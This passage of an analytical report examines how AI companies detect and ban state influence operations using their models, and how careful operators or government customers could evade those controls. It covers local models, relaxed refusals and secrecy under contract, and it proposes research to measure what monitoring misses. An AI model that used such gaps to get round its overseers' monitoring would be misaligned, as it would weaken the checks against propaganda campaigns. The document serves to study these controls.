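The companies argue that their controls disrupt operations and expose them early. Anthropic, for example, closed the French advertising agency's account before the agency's invented news sites had built a real audience. One discovery can also lead to many removals, as when OpenAI's work on the Burke Institute helped Meta find the institute's Facebook and Instagram accounts. "Stop News" gave up most of its AI images. Even if operators continue, extra work and lost accounts make their operations harder to run.

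Sceptics can reply that the controls mostly catch careless people. The Iranian officials told Claude where they worked. The Chinese police-linked user brought ChatGPT a report on the campaign that ChatGPT had just refused to help with. Operators who keep everything on a local model would make neither mistake. The Chinese case includes both careless and careful behaviour, because OpenAI caught the campaign's paperwork but did not find that its models had written any of the public posts.

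Both arguments can be right. Controls could expose careless operators and push careful ones towards local models at the same time. The disagreement is about how much propaganda the controls prevent, and the published cases cannot settle it because they include only the operators who were caught. Three kinds of evidence would help:

- *Mock operations.* An AI company could hire outside teams to imitate influence operators without publishing anything, and not tell its investigators. Some teams would be careless and others careful. If investigators found most of the careless teams but few of the careful ones, the sceptics would be right about monitoring.
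- *Operations found by other means.* When a leak or a court case reveals an operation, AI companies could search their records for it. The share of customers they had missed would be a direct measure of failure, provided that the original lead did not come from an AI company.
- *Before-and-after records.* Researchers could compare an operation's volume, languages and errors before and after a ban with those of similar operations that kept their accounts. A lasting fall would be evidence of real costs, and a quick recovery would favour the sceptics.

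"Stop News" is the closest thing to a before-and-after record, but it is ambiguous. The group changed its methods and remained obscure after the ban, but even before the ban it had been less successful than it seemed. So far, the evidence that the controls expose operations is much stronger than the evidence that they deter states.

### What if the government is the customer?

All these controls rely on the company being willing to act against the operator. None of the influence cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have published involves a government working under its own contract with the company. The UAE-directed operation comes closest, but Anthropic treated its user as a rule-breaker, not as an approved government customer.

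Most of the barriers would be weaker for an approved customer:

| Control | What could change under a government contract |
|---|---|
| Country block | It would not apply to the company's own government |
| Refusals | The company could relax them for approved work |
| Monitoring | Only staff with security clearance might see classified use |
| Bans | The company would risk losing the contract, and possibly other business |
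| Sharing and publication | Secrecy rules could prevent both |

OpenAI could in principle use its technical safeguards to block a Pentagon campaign that uses undisclosed AI personas. But the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, which gives every supplier a reason to avoid such a confrontation.

The remaining checks are the contract, the government's own oversight and the law, which restricts covert propaganda much less abroad than at home. An employee of the company or the government could also object or talk to a journalist, although disclosing classified work can be a crime.

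Quelle and colleagues drew their claims only from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, so their results do not show whether a model that refuses to spread a Kremlin story would also refuse one from the Pentagon. Researchers could test this by repeating the same four requests with false claims from past American campaigns, such as the one against China's Sinovac vaccine. That would test the public versions of the models, but a government customer may be using a version with different rules.
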